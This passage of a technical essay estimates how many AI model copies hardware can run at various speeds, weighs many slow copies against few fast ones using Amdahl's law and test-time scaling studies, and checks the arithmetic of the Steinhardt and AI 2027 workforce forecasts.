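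Each GB200 has a little over twice the memory of an H100, which explains only part of the difference. The rest comes from the size of the serving group, because the weights fill 78% of the memory on eight H100s but less than 4% on the rack. A company could also spread the model over 64 H100s and fit about 16 copies per chip, but those chips would be in eight separate machines with slower links between them.

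New hardware doesn't always have this effect. The GB300 rack does 50% more 4-bit operations per second than the GB200 rack but has the same memory bandwidth. If bandwidth is the limit, the GB300 runs no more copies than the GB200, so FLOP/s also overstates the growth in copies.

Estimates of the overall trend differ. In May, Epoch AI estimated that total compute was growing 3.4× a year and total memory bandwidth 4.1×. It expects the supply of tokens from a fixed model to grow 3.4× a year, because compute, the slower-growing resource, eventually becomes the limit. It argues that the supply of long-context tokens could grow as fast as bandwidth for a while, since long requests are "more deeply memory-bound", but it found hardly any difference when it modelled them.

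The table above suggests why. Long contexts make decoding depend on memory, but when none of the prompt is cached, prefill arithmetic is still the limit, so faster growth in bandwidth adds nothing. Faster growth could help a lot for agents with most of their prompt in the cache.

A measurement from November 2026 gives some support to this. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, combined this index with chip sales data and found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×.

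The 2.6× is well below the 3.4× from May, probably because growth in compute has slowed. Epoch AI's chip data shows that compute has grown by an average of about 3.3× a year since 2022. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6× in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, total compute will eventually grow about as fast.

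When the rack runs 790 cached agents, the simple count is 400 times too high. If agent capacity kept growing at 4.6× a year and compute at 2.6×, the error would shrink to about 230-fold after one year and 130-fold after two. A forecast based only on FLOP/s would therefore start much too high and then rise too slowly.

This growth can't continue indefinitely, because more memory and bandwidth don't add copies once arithmetic is the lowest limit. At 92.6% cached, the arithmetic and bandwidth limits are already almost equal on the GB200 rack, so doubling the bandwidth alone would add almost no copies. One year of 4.6× growth is therefore weak evidence that this rate will continue, unless models also come to need less arithmetic per token.

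### Taking the lowest limit

A better estimate requires the context length, the speed of each copy and the number of new input tokens per output token. We need the first two to work out the memory and the time available for a step. The calculation has four stages.

1. Find the working time in each pass. Divide the number of tokens a pass yields by the required speed, then subtract the fixed delay. At 35 tokens per second with one token per pass, this is 28.6 − 5 = 23.6 milliseconds.
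2. For the arithmetic limit, add up the time that one copy's arithmetic takes per pass, including attention and its share of new input. Divide the working time by this. The arithmetic time should use the rate that the chips sustain, not their peak.
3. For the bandwidth limit, multiply the working time by the bandwidth that the chips sustain. Subtract the weights, then divide by the amount of cache that each copy reads per pass.
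4. For the capacity limit, subtract the weights from the memory and divide by the amount of cache that each copy stores.

The number of copies per serving group is the lowest of the three limits. The bandwidth and capacity limits can depend on very different cache sizes, because models with sparse attention read only part of the cache they store.

Waiting agents whose caches stay in HBM count only towards the capacity limit. Zhu and colleagues calculated that there would be 1.9 of them for each active agent with a five-minute limit on storage. At that ratio, only about 990 of the 2,860 agents in the last row of the table would be writing at any moment.

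The required speed can affect the number of copies as much as the context does. With the whole prompt cached and no speculation, the rack runs 790 copies at 35 tokens per second. At 70 tokens per second, the working time falls to 9.3 milliseconds, including 2.9 milliseconds to read the weights, and the rack can run only about 245 copies. At 100 tokens per second, it can run about 80. Above roughly 127 tokens per second, the chips can't read all the weights in time at Epoch AI's 30%, so only a small batch that needs fewer of the experts could run faster.

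A single ratio between FLOP/s and copies can't cover all these cases. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues for serving agents with a wider mix of processors, memory and networks, because the arithmetic they need relative to bandwidth and memory capacity varies substantially with the task and the model.

To get from one rack to a worldwide count, a forecaster also needs the number of racks. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected HBM shipments, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips companies can make.

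Direct tests can check the result for an actual system. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* describes a benchmark that replays coding sessions with contexts that grow beyond 100,000 tokens, keeping earlier turns in the cache and processing only the new ones. The benchmark adds agents until the system misses its targets for writing speed or the wait before the first token. Artificial Analysis reports the result as agents per megawatt of measured power, which lets readers compare machines at the same speed without using peak FLOP/s.

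## When are a few fast copies worth more than many slow ones?

On the same chips, many slow copies write more tokens in total than a few fast ones, but a project can't always keep them all busy. When a step needs the result of the step before it, extra copies have to wait, and only a faster copy gets the result sooner. The best mix depends on how much of the work has to happen in order and how long the copies wait for other things.

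### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the sequential part of a program limits how much it can gain from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, applies the same law to AI agents. Suppose one copy at normal speed needs time T for a project, and a share f of the work is sequential. With n copies that each run s times as fast, the project takes

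T × (f + (1 − f) / n) / s

If 20% of the work is sequential, extra copies can make the project at most five times as fast. A hundred copies already make it 4.8 times as fast.

The table compares 10,000 copies at normal speed with 1,000 copies at four times that speed, for a project that would take one normal copy 1,000 days. The ratio of ten normal copies to one that is four times as fast is close to what Google measured for PaLM 540B. In the last two rows, a normal copy spends half its time waiting for tools, experiments or people, and these waits don't get shorter when the copy gets faster.

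| Sequential share | Time spent waiting | 10,000 normal copies | 1,000 fast copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 200.1 days | 50.2 days |
| 1% | none | 10.1 days | 2.7 days |
| 0% | none | 0.10 days | 0.25 days |
| 20% | half | 200.1 days | 125.5 days |
| 1% | half | 10.1 days | 6.9 days |

With 20% sequential work, the fast copies finish in just over a quarter of the time, although they write only 40% as many tokens per second. The normal copies finish the parallel part in two hours, but 9,999 of them are idle during the 200 days of sequential work. Even with 1% sequential work, the fast copies finish much sooner. The normal copies finish first only if less than about 0.02% of the work is sequential, or about five hours of the 1,000 days.

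Waiting takes up 80% of a fast copy's time and shrinks the fast copies' advantage to about 1.6-fold at 20% and 1.5-fold at 1%. This assumes that the waits are spread evenly over the work. If they all fall in the parallel part, the fast copies keep nearly their full advantage.

These examples favour speed partly because 10,000 copies are far too many for one such project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, the principle that extra processors can do more work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. Suppose a company has 1,000 separate projects of this size, each 20% sequential and without waits. Ten normal copies per project finish in 280 days, and one fast copy per project finishes only slightly sooner, in 250. If the company has 10,000 projects instead, the same normal copies finish them all in 1,000 days, while the fast ones need 2,500.

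Amdahl's formula also leaves out coordination overhead. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for it by multiplying n by an efficiency E, as a rough guide and not a measured law. If E were only 10%, the 20% project would take 200.8 days instead of 200.1, because most of the copies were idle anyway. But a fixed E probably overstates the efficiency of large teams, since 10,000 copies have about 50 million pairs that might need to communicate, 100 times as many as 1,000 copies have.

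*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested the law on teams of agents that wrote a maths library, built a data pipeline and drew images with code. The share of the work that could be done in parallel was 90%, 50% or 20%. Teams generally sped up more on the more parallel tasks, as the law predicts, but the gains depended on the model.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

Amdahl's law takes the sequential share of a task as given. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress on many important problems, such as reasoning and decision-making, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. In its Sudoku example, a solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, while each square in a hard puzzle depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may need as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra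 processors speed up only the easy ones.

The formal version uses a class of problems called TC. A problem is in TC if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with a width that grows no faster than a power of the input size and a depth that grows no faster than a power of the input size's logarithm. For a million inputs, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the circuit might need 20² = 400 layers instead of a million steps. The paper calls problems in TC parallel and all others inherently serial. Exponentially many processors could still replace the sequential steps in a serial problem, but building that many would be impractical.

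The argument combines results with different standings:

- **Assumed.** Some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps lie outside TC. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- **Proved in earlier work.** A single forward pass of a transformer, the usual kind of language model, can solve only problems in a small part of TC, because it has a fixed number of layers. Writing tokens one after another removes this limit.
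- **Proved in the paper.** Diffusion models, which refine an answer over many rounds, stay within the same small part of TC under certain conditions, even with unlimited rounds. In some specially constructed decision problems, even choosing nearly the best action is inherently serial.
- **Conjectured.** Simulating interacting particles, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial in general.

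The conjecture about mathematics rests on the resemblance between a solution to a school maths problem and a chain of arithmetic steps. Evaluating such chains is, in the worst case, among the hardest problems to run in parallel. But according to the paper, many practical cases may have parallel solutions, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The paper also notes that when a problem's number of possibilities grows very rapidly, the total amount of computation matters more than its order.

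All of the paper's evidence comes from other researchers' experiments. In one set of tests on four maths benchmarks, longer chains of reasoning beat majority voting among separate answers at the same token budget. In a simulated walking task, a neural network with 8 narrow layers beat one with 4 layers that were 16 times as wide. Depth was the better use of computation in those tests, but this doesn't prove that the tasks are inherently serial, since a better parallel method might exist.

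The theory is also stated in terms of steps rather than hours. A copy running at 50 tokens per second writes over 4 million tokens a day, so even a slow copy can take a great many sequential steps if it has time. Under the hypothesis, then, speed is valuable only when someone needs the answer soon.

### One long run or many parallel ones

Several experiments give a model the same number of tokens, either in one long run or split across many shorter ones. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, did this with a 36-billion-weight model and 456 hard programming problems. In the sequential runs, the model wrote a solution, checked it eight times and used a negative verdict to revise it, for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel runs, it wrote up to 16 separate solutions, and the software picked the one with the most positive verdicts.

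| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 60,000 | 34% |
| Parallel | 160,000 | 45% |
| Sequential | 160,000 | 49% |
| Sequential, where it levels off | 500,000 | 55% |
| Both, 16 runs of up to 16 rounds | 7.6 million | 61% |

Sequential work used the tokens better because the model learned from each attempt before starting the next. Poor checking also hurt the parallel runs' results. In a related test, at least one of eight solutions was correct for about 54% of the problems, but the software ended up with a correct solution for only 48%.

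Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found that sequential refinement beat parallel voting in 95.6% of configurations across five open models and three benchmarks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested long tasks in which a model must carry out many steps correctly. Majority voting helped only slightly, much less than letting the model reason before each answer using a similar number of tokens.

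*ParaThinker* (2025) reports the opposite at a very large budget. A majority vote among 64 answers of up to 32,000 tokens each was far more accurate than one long answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) suggests this is because a model working alone tends to get stuck repeating the same answers. Budget size probably explains part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also saw their sequential runs level off, and beyond that point only adding more runs helped.

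These comparisons use equal token budgets, which leave out the higher price of fast tokens, so they don't directly show whether speed is worth buying. In the Amdahl example, a fast copy's tokens cost 2.5 times as much. The money for 160,000 normal tokens would buy only 64,000 fast ones, barely enough for one solution to a programming problem. On the figures above, the fast copy would solve about 34% of problems, compared with 45% for parallel runs at normal speed. Sequential work at normal speed would solve 49%, but it takes longer than the parallel runs.

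### Teams that talk to each other

Agents can also divide a task and exchange messages. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. With 1,000 tokens for reasoning, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the teams averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent's lead over the best team shrank to 0.3 points.

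Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Messages that agents write from a context can't contain more information about the answer than the context itself. But a single agent benefits only if it uses that context well. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a team that worked in stages did better than a single agent. A large project also produces more text than one agent can hold in its context, so the comparison may be a poor guide to such projects.

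The results vary much more on tasks where agents use tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs with matched computation. A team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent on a planning task where each step constrains the next. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could solve more than about 45% of a task. The statistical model behind this threshold explains only a little over a third of the variation, so it is a weak guide to newer AI models.

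*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) is more favourable to using many copies. It divided 100 agents, all running an open model with 27 billion weights, into teams of different sizes. Teams of an intermediate size did better than 100 agents working alone or a single team of 100. When the number of agents rose from 10 to 20, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score if the agents worked in teams, but 0.64% if they worked alone.

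Teams of ten also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. This comparison favors the small model, because it uses the cost of chips for the small model and OpenAI's prices, which include a profit margin, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents working in parallel, which found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages.

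If 10,000 agents had run for the whole 88 hours, each would have averaged about 41 tokens per second, including any waiting. That is close to GPT-6 Astra's Standard speed, which is about 38 tokens per second if Ultrafast, at 300, is eight times as fast. OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen more agents over faster ones. Each agent would have sent a message about every 20 minutes, so most pairs of agents never wrote to each other directly.

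Parts of the search ran in parallel. OpenAI gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Some groups tried to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Other important steps were sequential. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and later passed each group's most useful ideas to the others.

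One success can't show that 10,000 agents at this speed was the best choice, because OpenAI didn't try the alternatives. A thousand agents at four times the speed would have written 40% as many tokens in 88 hours. They might have finished earlier if long chains of reasoning took up most of the time, or failed if the proof depended on trying many approaches. OpenAI also switched to a better version of the model partway through, which may have mattered more than the number of agents.

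The cost of the Navier–Stokes work also doesn't show whether a smaller, faster group would have been better, because nobody knows what that group would have needed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

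There was at least one other route. In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Their work came after OpenAI had published its proof, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable.

### How much customers value speed

Erdil tried to infer the value of speed from the market. He assumes that a token's value to a customer rises as speed to a power α, and that customers choose the service with the highest

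speed^α / price

At the best speed for a customer, making the service 1% faster raises its price by α percent. At lower speeds, extra speed is worth more than it costs. Erdil calculated how cost rises with speed for several models, then looked for an α at which customers would choose the speeds providers offered in 2024. A value of about 3 fitted best, although some of his tables use 4.

The estimate depends on his cost model being right. If speed costs more than the model assumes, customers must value it more than the estimate suggests. The cubic relationship also can't hold at every speed, because it would make a token that arrives ten times as fast worth a thousand times as much.

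We can also learn little from it about autonomous agents. In 2024, many customers were probably people reading answers as they appeared, so faster answers directly saved them time. For an agent, the value of speed depends on deadlines, time spent waiting, and how much of the work must be done in sequence. In the example with 10,000 separate projects, a company that cares only about finishing them all would pay nothing extra for speed, but if it had a single urgent project, it might pay a great deal.

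### The cases for speed and for numbers

People who expect serial speed to matter more point out that new ideas build on old ones. A thousand copies can propose a thousand experiments at once, but the best next experiment often depends on the last result. A fast copy can also do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but when each step depends on the one before, several slow copies can't finish sooner than one.

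Speed may matter most in a contest. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives the example of a financial trader who wins most of the trades by being a nanosecond faster. It also argues that speed can make up for lower intelligence, as when a simple robot hand wins at rock-paper-scissors by reacting to its opponent's move. A tiny lead decides both contests, so they are weaker evidence about research, where a slower group can still use what a faster one publishes.

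Many slow copies can produce more in total than a few fast ones. This is useful because companies usually have many tasks to do, and trying different approaches often helps with hard problems, especially when a computer can check the answers. Fast copies also still have to wait for tools, experiments and people, which limits the benefit of their speed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats human judgement as the sequential part of the work, and in that case neither more copies nor faster ones can remove the limit that human judgement sets.

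A company can run its copies at different speeds. In the Amdahl example with no waits, one fast copy could do the sequential part while 9,990 normal ones share the rest. With a sequential share of 20%, the project takes 50.1 days, slightly less than with 1,000 fast copies. At 1%, it takes 2.6 days instead of 2.7, and the company keeps almost all its capacity for other projects. In practice, the company would have to set aside at least one whole serving group for fast copies. It would also have to know which steps are holding up the project, which in research may become clear only afterwards.

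## What have forecasts of AI workforces assumed about copies and speed?

To choose between more copies and faster ones, a company needs to know how many copies its chips can run at each speed. Two well-known forecasts, one for 2030 and one for 2027, give several combinations of copy count and speed, with enough of the arithmetic to check them.

### 1.8 million copies in 2030

Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, estimates the number of copies from the computation used in training, because a company that has trained a model still has the chips and can run copies on them. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and generating each token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The training computation could have produced about 900 billion tokens. Steinhardt puts human thinking at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, per minute, so a person would take 3,400 years to think that many tokens.

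For 2030, Steinhardt projects 10²⁸ training operations, 33,000 times as many as for GPT-3. Companies usually split extra training computation evenly between a larger model and more text. A larger model needs more computation per token, so the years of work grow only with the square root of training computation, or about 180-fold. Steinhardt lowers this to about 100-fold because text may run out, then multiplies by 4 because GPT-3 was four times too large for its training budget. His result is 1.8 million years of work, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. The rounded factors give only 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with the range.

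This is a FLOP count, although it starts from the operations chips actually perform in training rather than their peak rate. It leaves out attention, prompt processing (prefill) and cache memory. In the example of Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, attention and prefill alone cut the number of copies 13-fold, even with short prompts.

Steinhardt expects copies to run at 5 times human speed, or about 42 tokens per second, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. That estimate has been close so far, since OpenAI's Standard speeds in late 2026 work out to about 38 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra and 54 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

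At 5 times human speed, 1.8 million copies would do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. But that requires enough chips to repeat the training run in 2.4 months, and elsewhere in the post Steinhardt allows up to 1.2 years for training. If training took that long, the chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at 5 times human speed, a sixth of the 1.8 million. He separately estimates from demand that the company would need about 1 million copies at human speed if 250 million people a day each asked for a few minutes' worth of text. He adds that a company could buy more chips after training and perhaps run ten times as many copies.

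The larger figure spread more widely. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, converts it to about 40 million people working 40-hour weeks, which is more than the number of software engineers in the world. With a training run of 1.2 years, the same conversion gives about 6.6 million people.

### A year's work in three days

Steinhardt also describes a faster option, based on his rule that copies can run k² times as fast if the company accepts 1/k of the throughput. With k = 5, the copies speed up from 5 to 125 times human speed, and each one does a year's work in about three days. The post originally gave "1/5 as many copies" at this speed, or 360,000.

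Total output falls to a fifth. Each copy is 25 times as fast, so that output comes from only 1/125 as many copies, or 14,400.

| Version | Copies | Speed compared with a human | Tokens per second, all copies | Years of work in three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow copies | 1,800,000 | 5× | 75 million | 72,000 |
| Fast copies, as first published | 360,000 | 125× | 375 million | 360,000 |
| Fast copies, by Steinhardt's rule | 14,400 | 125× | 15 million | 14,400 |
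| The same, with a 1.2-year training run | 2,400 | 125× | 2.5 million | 2,400 |

In the published version, speeding up the AI copies also makes the same chips produce five times as many tokens, which is impossible under the rule. A commenter reported that Tom Davidson, who models how fast AI could advance, had found the error, and that the original number amounted to "getting compute for free". Steinhardt replied that he had fixed it, but at least one copy of the post still has the old number.

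With the correction, the fast copies take 2.4 months instead of three days to do 360,000 years of work. The slow copies do five times as much work in total, but each does only about 15 days of work in three days. The fast option is therefore useful for a project that needs a year of sequential thought within a week, but wasteful for nearly everything else.

A speed of 125 times human may also be out of reach, because it means generating about 1,040 tokens per second with a model that, by Steinhardt's scaling, would have around 8 trillion weights. The forecast for 2027 assumes a similar model and top speed, and gives enough detail to test both.

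### The two ends of the AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its authors later added that 2027 was their single most likely year for such AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how many copies of its AI the leading company could use for research.

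Dean counts memory and bandwidth instead of FLOP/s. Dean assumes a hypothetical chip with 17.8 TB of memory, 720 TB/s of bandwidth and the arithmetic capacity of 100 H100s. The chip has 60 times the silicon area of an H100, so it is closer to a rack of today's chips than to a single one. The model has 10 trillion weights at 4 bits each, or 5 TB, and each copy has a context of 20,000 tokens.

The table shows the two extremes for 1,000 of these chips.

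| | Slow end | Fast end |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per serving group | 1 | 10 |
| Copies per group | 440 | 10 |
| Copies in total | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Read per step | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

Going from the slow end to the fast end makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total throughput to about a fifteenth, so each fast copy replaces 440 slow ones. Under Steinhardt's rule, it would replace only about 164. Nearly all of the lost throughput comes from sharing each read of the weights among fewer copies. The chips read 36 GB per token at the slow end and about 530 GB at the fast end.

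The fast end uses hardware inefficiently even in this simple model, because ten chips use only 5.3 TB of their 178 TB of memory. With 100 copies per group instead of 10, each copy would slow to 960 tokens per second, but total output would be seven times as high.

Dean expects the company to choose something in between. Dean's central case for early 2027 is 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips. Dean doesn't describe the serving groups, but four-chip groups running 300 copies each would give exactly these numbers. Together, the copies would write 69 million tokens per second, close to the 75 million that Steinhardt's slow copies would write in 2030.

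Speeds relative to humans are harder to compare. Dean calls 230 tokens per second about 20 times human thinking speed, but by Steinhardt's measure it is 28 times. Steinhardt also cites an estimate that human thought, expanded into full sentences, is about 4,200 words per minute. The AI copies in his forecast would be slower than people by that estimate.

### A context of 20,000 tokens

At the slow end, 440 copies share 11 TB, so each has a 25 GB cache, or 1.25 MB per token. Dean gives the model 250 layers and vectors of 50,000 numbers. Storing full keys and values at 4 bits per number would take 250 GB per copy, so the forecast implies a tenfold saving from something like grouped-query attention.

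Coding agents now have median contexts of roughly 120,000 to 140,000 tokens. The next table repeats the calculation with 200,000 tokens per copy and the same cache per token.

| Setting | Chips | With 20,000 tokens | With 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end | 1,000 | 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second | 44,000 at 45 |
| Central case | 4,000 | 300,000 at 230 | 30,000 at 230 |
| Fast end | 1,000 | 1,000 at 1,350 | 1,000 at 960 |

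Longer contexts greatly increase the computing resources needed to run many copies but hardly change those needed to run copies fast. With contexts of 200,000 tokens, the fastest copies run 21 times as fast as the slowest, and the company gives up only half its throughput by choosing them, because batching saves little when caches make up most of the data read from memory.

The forecast assumes a context that is too short for today's agents and a cache per token that is probably too large. Kimi K3 adds about 28 KB per token and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 4.9 KB. At 28 KB, a context of 200,000 tokens takes 5.6 GB plus K3's small fixed tables, well under Dean's 25 GB. A model with 10 trillion weights might need more than K3, but 25 GB per copy is still a reasonable allowance.

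### The missing arithmetic

Dean calculates only the time for reading memory and leaves out the time for arithmetic. This shortcut is common for decoding but fails here.

A chip equal to 100 H100s would have a peak of about 400 PFLOP/s at 4 bits, if halving the bits per number doubles the rate. A dense model with 10 trillion weights needs 20 trillion operations per token. At the slow end, each chip generates 19,800 tokens per second, which requires 396 PFLOP/s, or 99% of its peak. The central case requires 86%. Epoch AI found that real chips sustain about 65% of peak when they serve Kimi, and at that rate the central case falls from 300,000 copies to about 226,000.

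Processing prompts reduces the number of copies much further. If the copies process four new input tokens for each token they write, as in a late request of a coding session, each written token requires five times as much arithmetic. The 4,000 chips can then run only about 45,000 copies at 230 tokens per second.

A mixture-of-experts model would largely avoid this problem, since it might do arithmetic with only a tenth of its weights. Dean converts such models to a "dense-equivalent" size but gives no separate figure for their arithmetic, so it's unclear from the forecast how serious the shortage would be.

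### Can a copy write 1,350 tokens per second?

For the fastest copies, Dean assumes that the links between the ten chips cause no delay. At 1,350 tokens per second, each token takes 0.74 milliseconds. With 250 layers and four exchanges per layer, the chips exchange results 1,000 times per token. Each exchange could take at most 0.74 microseconds, even if the chips did nothing else. In Erdil's model of H100 systems, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds.

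Reading the weights and caches takes 0.73 milliseconds. The table adds various delays to that, assuming the chips don't read while they wait.

| Exchange time | Exchanges per layer | Delay per token | Tokens per second, each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in the forecast | – | 0 ms | about 1,370 |
| 1.4 microseconds, the calculated limit for GB200s | 2 | 0.7 ms | 700 |
| 2.4 microseconds, measured on 64 GB200s | 2 | 1.2 ms | 520 |
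| 2.4 microseconds | 4 | 2.4 ms | 320 |
| 6.8 microseconds, H100s | 4 | 6.8 ms | 130 |

With ten chips, faster links alone can't close the gap, because reading from memory takes nearly all the available time. With 20 chips, reading takes half as long, and two exchanges per layer would fit if each took 0.75 microseconds. That is about half the time GB200s need to move even a tiny piece of data. If the chips could load all their weights while waiting for these exchanges, each exchange could take 1.5 microseconds, which is close to what GB200s can do in theory.

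Speculative decoding is more promising. At 520 passes per second, each pass has to yield 2.6 tokens. If the model accepts 80% of drafted tokens, a draft of five yields 3.4, which leaves about 0.6 milliseconds to write the draft. A very small draft model could write it in that time. With H100 delays, each pass would have to yield ten tokens. At a 90% acceptance rate, that would require infinitely long drafts that take no time to write.

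A shallower model would also help. With Kimi K3's 93 layers, the ten chips would reach about 850 tokens per second at GB200 delays, without speculative decoding. Dean was "relatively confident" that communication wouldn't change the trade-off much. This is fair at the slow end, where 1.2 milliseconds of delay lowers the speed only from 45 to 43 tokens per second, but at the fast end communication delay removes more than half the speed.

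### The central case and the hardware of late 2026

The forecast's central case is for the first quarter of 2027, so today's hardware is a fair comparison, and the forecast's chip no longer looks exotic beside it. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes racks of 72 Rubin chips with 288 GB of memory each. A rack therefore has about 20.7 TB, somewhat more than the forecast's chip. NVIDIA specifies 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth per Rubin chip. Compared with the forecast's chip, a rack has almost twice the bandwidth and more than six times the 4-bit arithmetic throughput.

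Supply also looks plausible. The 4,000 chips in the forecast have a combined bandwidth of 2,880 PB/s, about as much as 2,000 Rubin racks. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that NVIDIA now ships more than 1,000 such racks a month across all its customers.

In Dean's forecast, the leading company has about 17% of the world's AI compute in early 2027 and uses 6% of that, or about 1% of the total, to run AI researchers. The 48,000 Blackwell racks that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 had about 27,600 PB/s of memory bandwidth and made up 40% of the world's compute. If those racks also had 40% of the world's bandwidth, and the total then grew 4.1-fold, it would reach about 280,000 PB/s by the end of 2026. 1% of that is about 2,800 PB/s, almost exactly Dean's number. Growth has probably been somewhat slower, but Dean's estimate of the hardware available for AI researchers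 was still good.

It is less clear whether that hardware could run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. In the table, Dean's model runs on Rubin racks, with one serving group per rack and 25 GB of cache per copy. The table adds one consideration at a time.

| Included in the count | Copies per rack | Racks for 300,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 40 | 7,400 |
| Plus two exchanges per layer at 2.4 microseconds | 0 | – |
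| Plus speculative decoding, and arithmetic at 65% of peak | 240 | 1,240 |
| Plus four new input tokens per token written | 60 | 5,000 |

Without speculative decoding, a copy can't reach 230 tokens per second, because reading the weights and exchanging results takes 4.8 milliseconds per token and that speed allows only 4.3. Speculative decoding relaxes this limit by giving a copy three tokens from each pass, assuming four drafted tokens and no time spent on drafting. The central case then fits comfortably within 2,000 racks. If the copies also had new input to process, the same racks would run about 120,000 of them.

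The speed of 230 tokens per second is about six times GPT-6 Astra's Standard speed. OpenAI's Ultrafast service is faster still, but it started on Cerebras wafers, which are poorly suited to the model in the forecast. The model's 5 TB of weights would fill 114 wafers, even without counting any caches.

Dean's forecast also implies far more AI labour than any published project has used. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Dean's 300,000 copies would write as many tokens in about half an hour.

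### When each answer takes more computation

Both forecasts count streams of text, but a model may need many tokens, or several streams, to produce one good answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, considers what happens if AI companies improve their models mainly by using more computation for each answer. If a new model needs 100 times as much computation per answer as an equally capable one, the company can run it on only 1% as many tasks at once. Ord describes this as 100 times fewer copies, but says it could also be seen as the same number working 100 times more slowly.

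Which description fits depends on how the model uses the computation. If it makes 100 attempts in parallel, Dean's 300,000 streams amount to 3,000 workers at full speed. If it writes one chain of reasoning 100 times as long, there are still 300,000 workers, but each takes 100 times as long to answer. The long chain also fills the cache, so the chips can run fewer streams at once.

Even ordinary reasoning reduces how fast a copy produces finished text. In a rough check of how much OpenAI's staff used its models in 2024, Dean assumes eight tokens of hidden reasoning for each token of the answer. At that ratio, a copy running at 230 tokens per second produces only about 26 tokens of finished text per second. People also think before they write, so the difference matters mainly when a forecast compares an AI's total output with the speed of human speech or writing.

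The loss is smaller if only some tasks need the extra effort. Ord points out that a company can use 1,000 times more computation on a hard maths problem than on an easy one. If 1% of tasks need 1,000 times the computation and the rest need no extra, the average computation per task rises about 11-fold, and the company can do about an eleventh as many tasks.

### The assumptions behind each forecast

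Steinhardt's number of copies depends mainly on the assumption that a company could turn all its training computation into output tokens within 2.4 months. Prompts, attention and a longer training run would each lower the number by a large factor, while buying more chips would raise it. The option of fewer, faster copies also requires the k² rule to hold at over 1,000 tokens per second, where delay between chips has usually become the main limit on speed.

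Dean's forecast for early 2027 depends more on how little new text the copies have to read than on the 20,000-token context. For the end of 2027, the more important assumption is that better algorithms shrink the model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion while making it far more capable. Dean therefore expects 10,000 chips to run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. Writing those tokens would take about 26% of the chips' peak arithmetic with 2 trillion weights, compared with 129% with 10 trillion.

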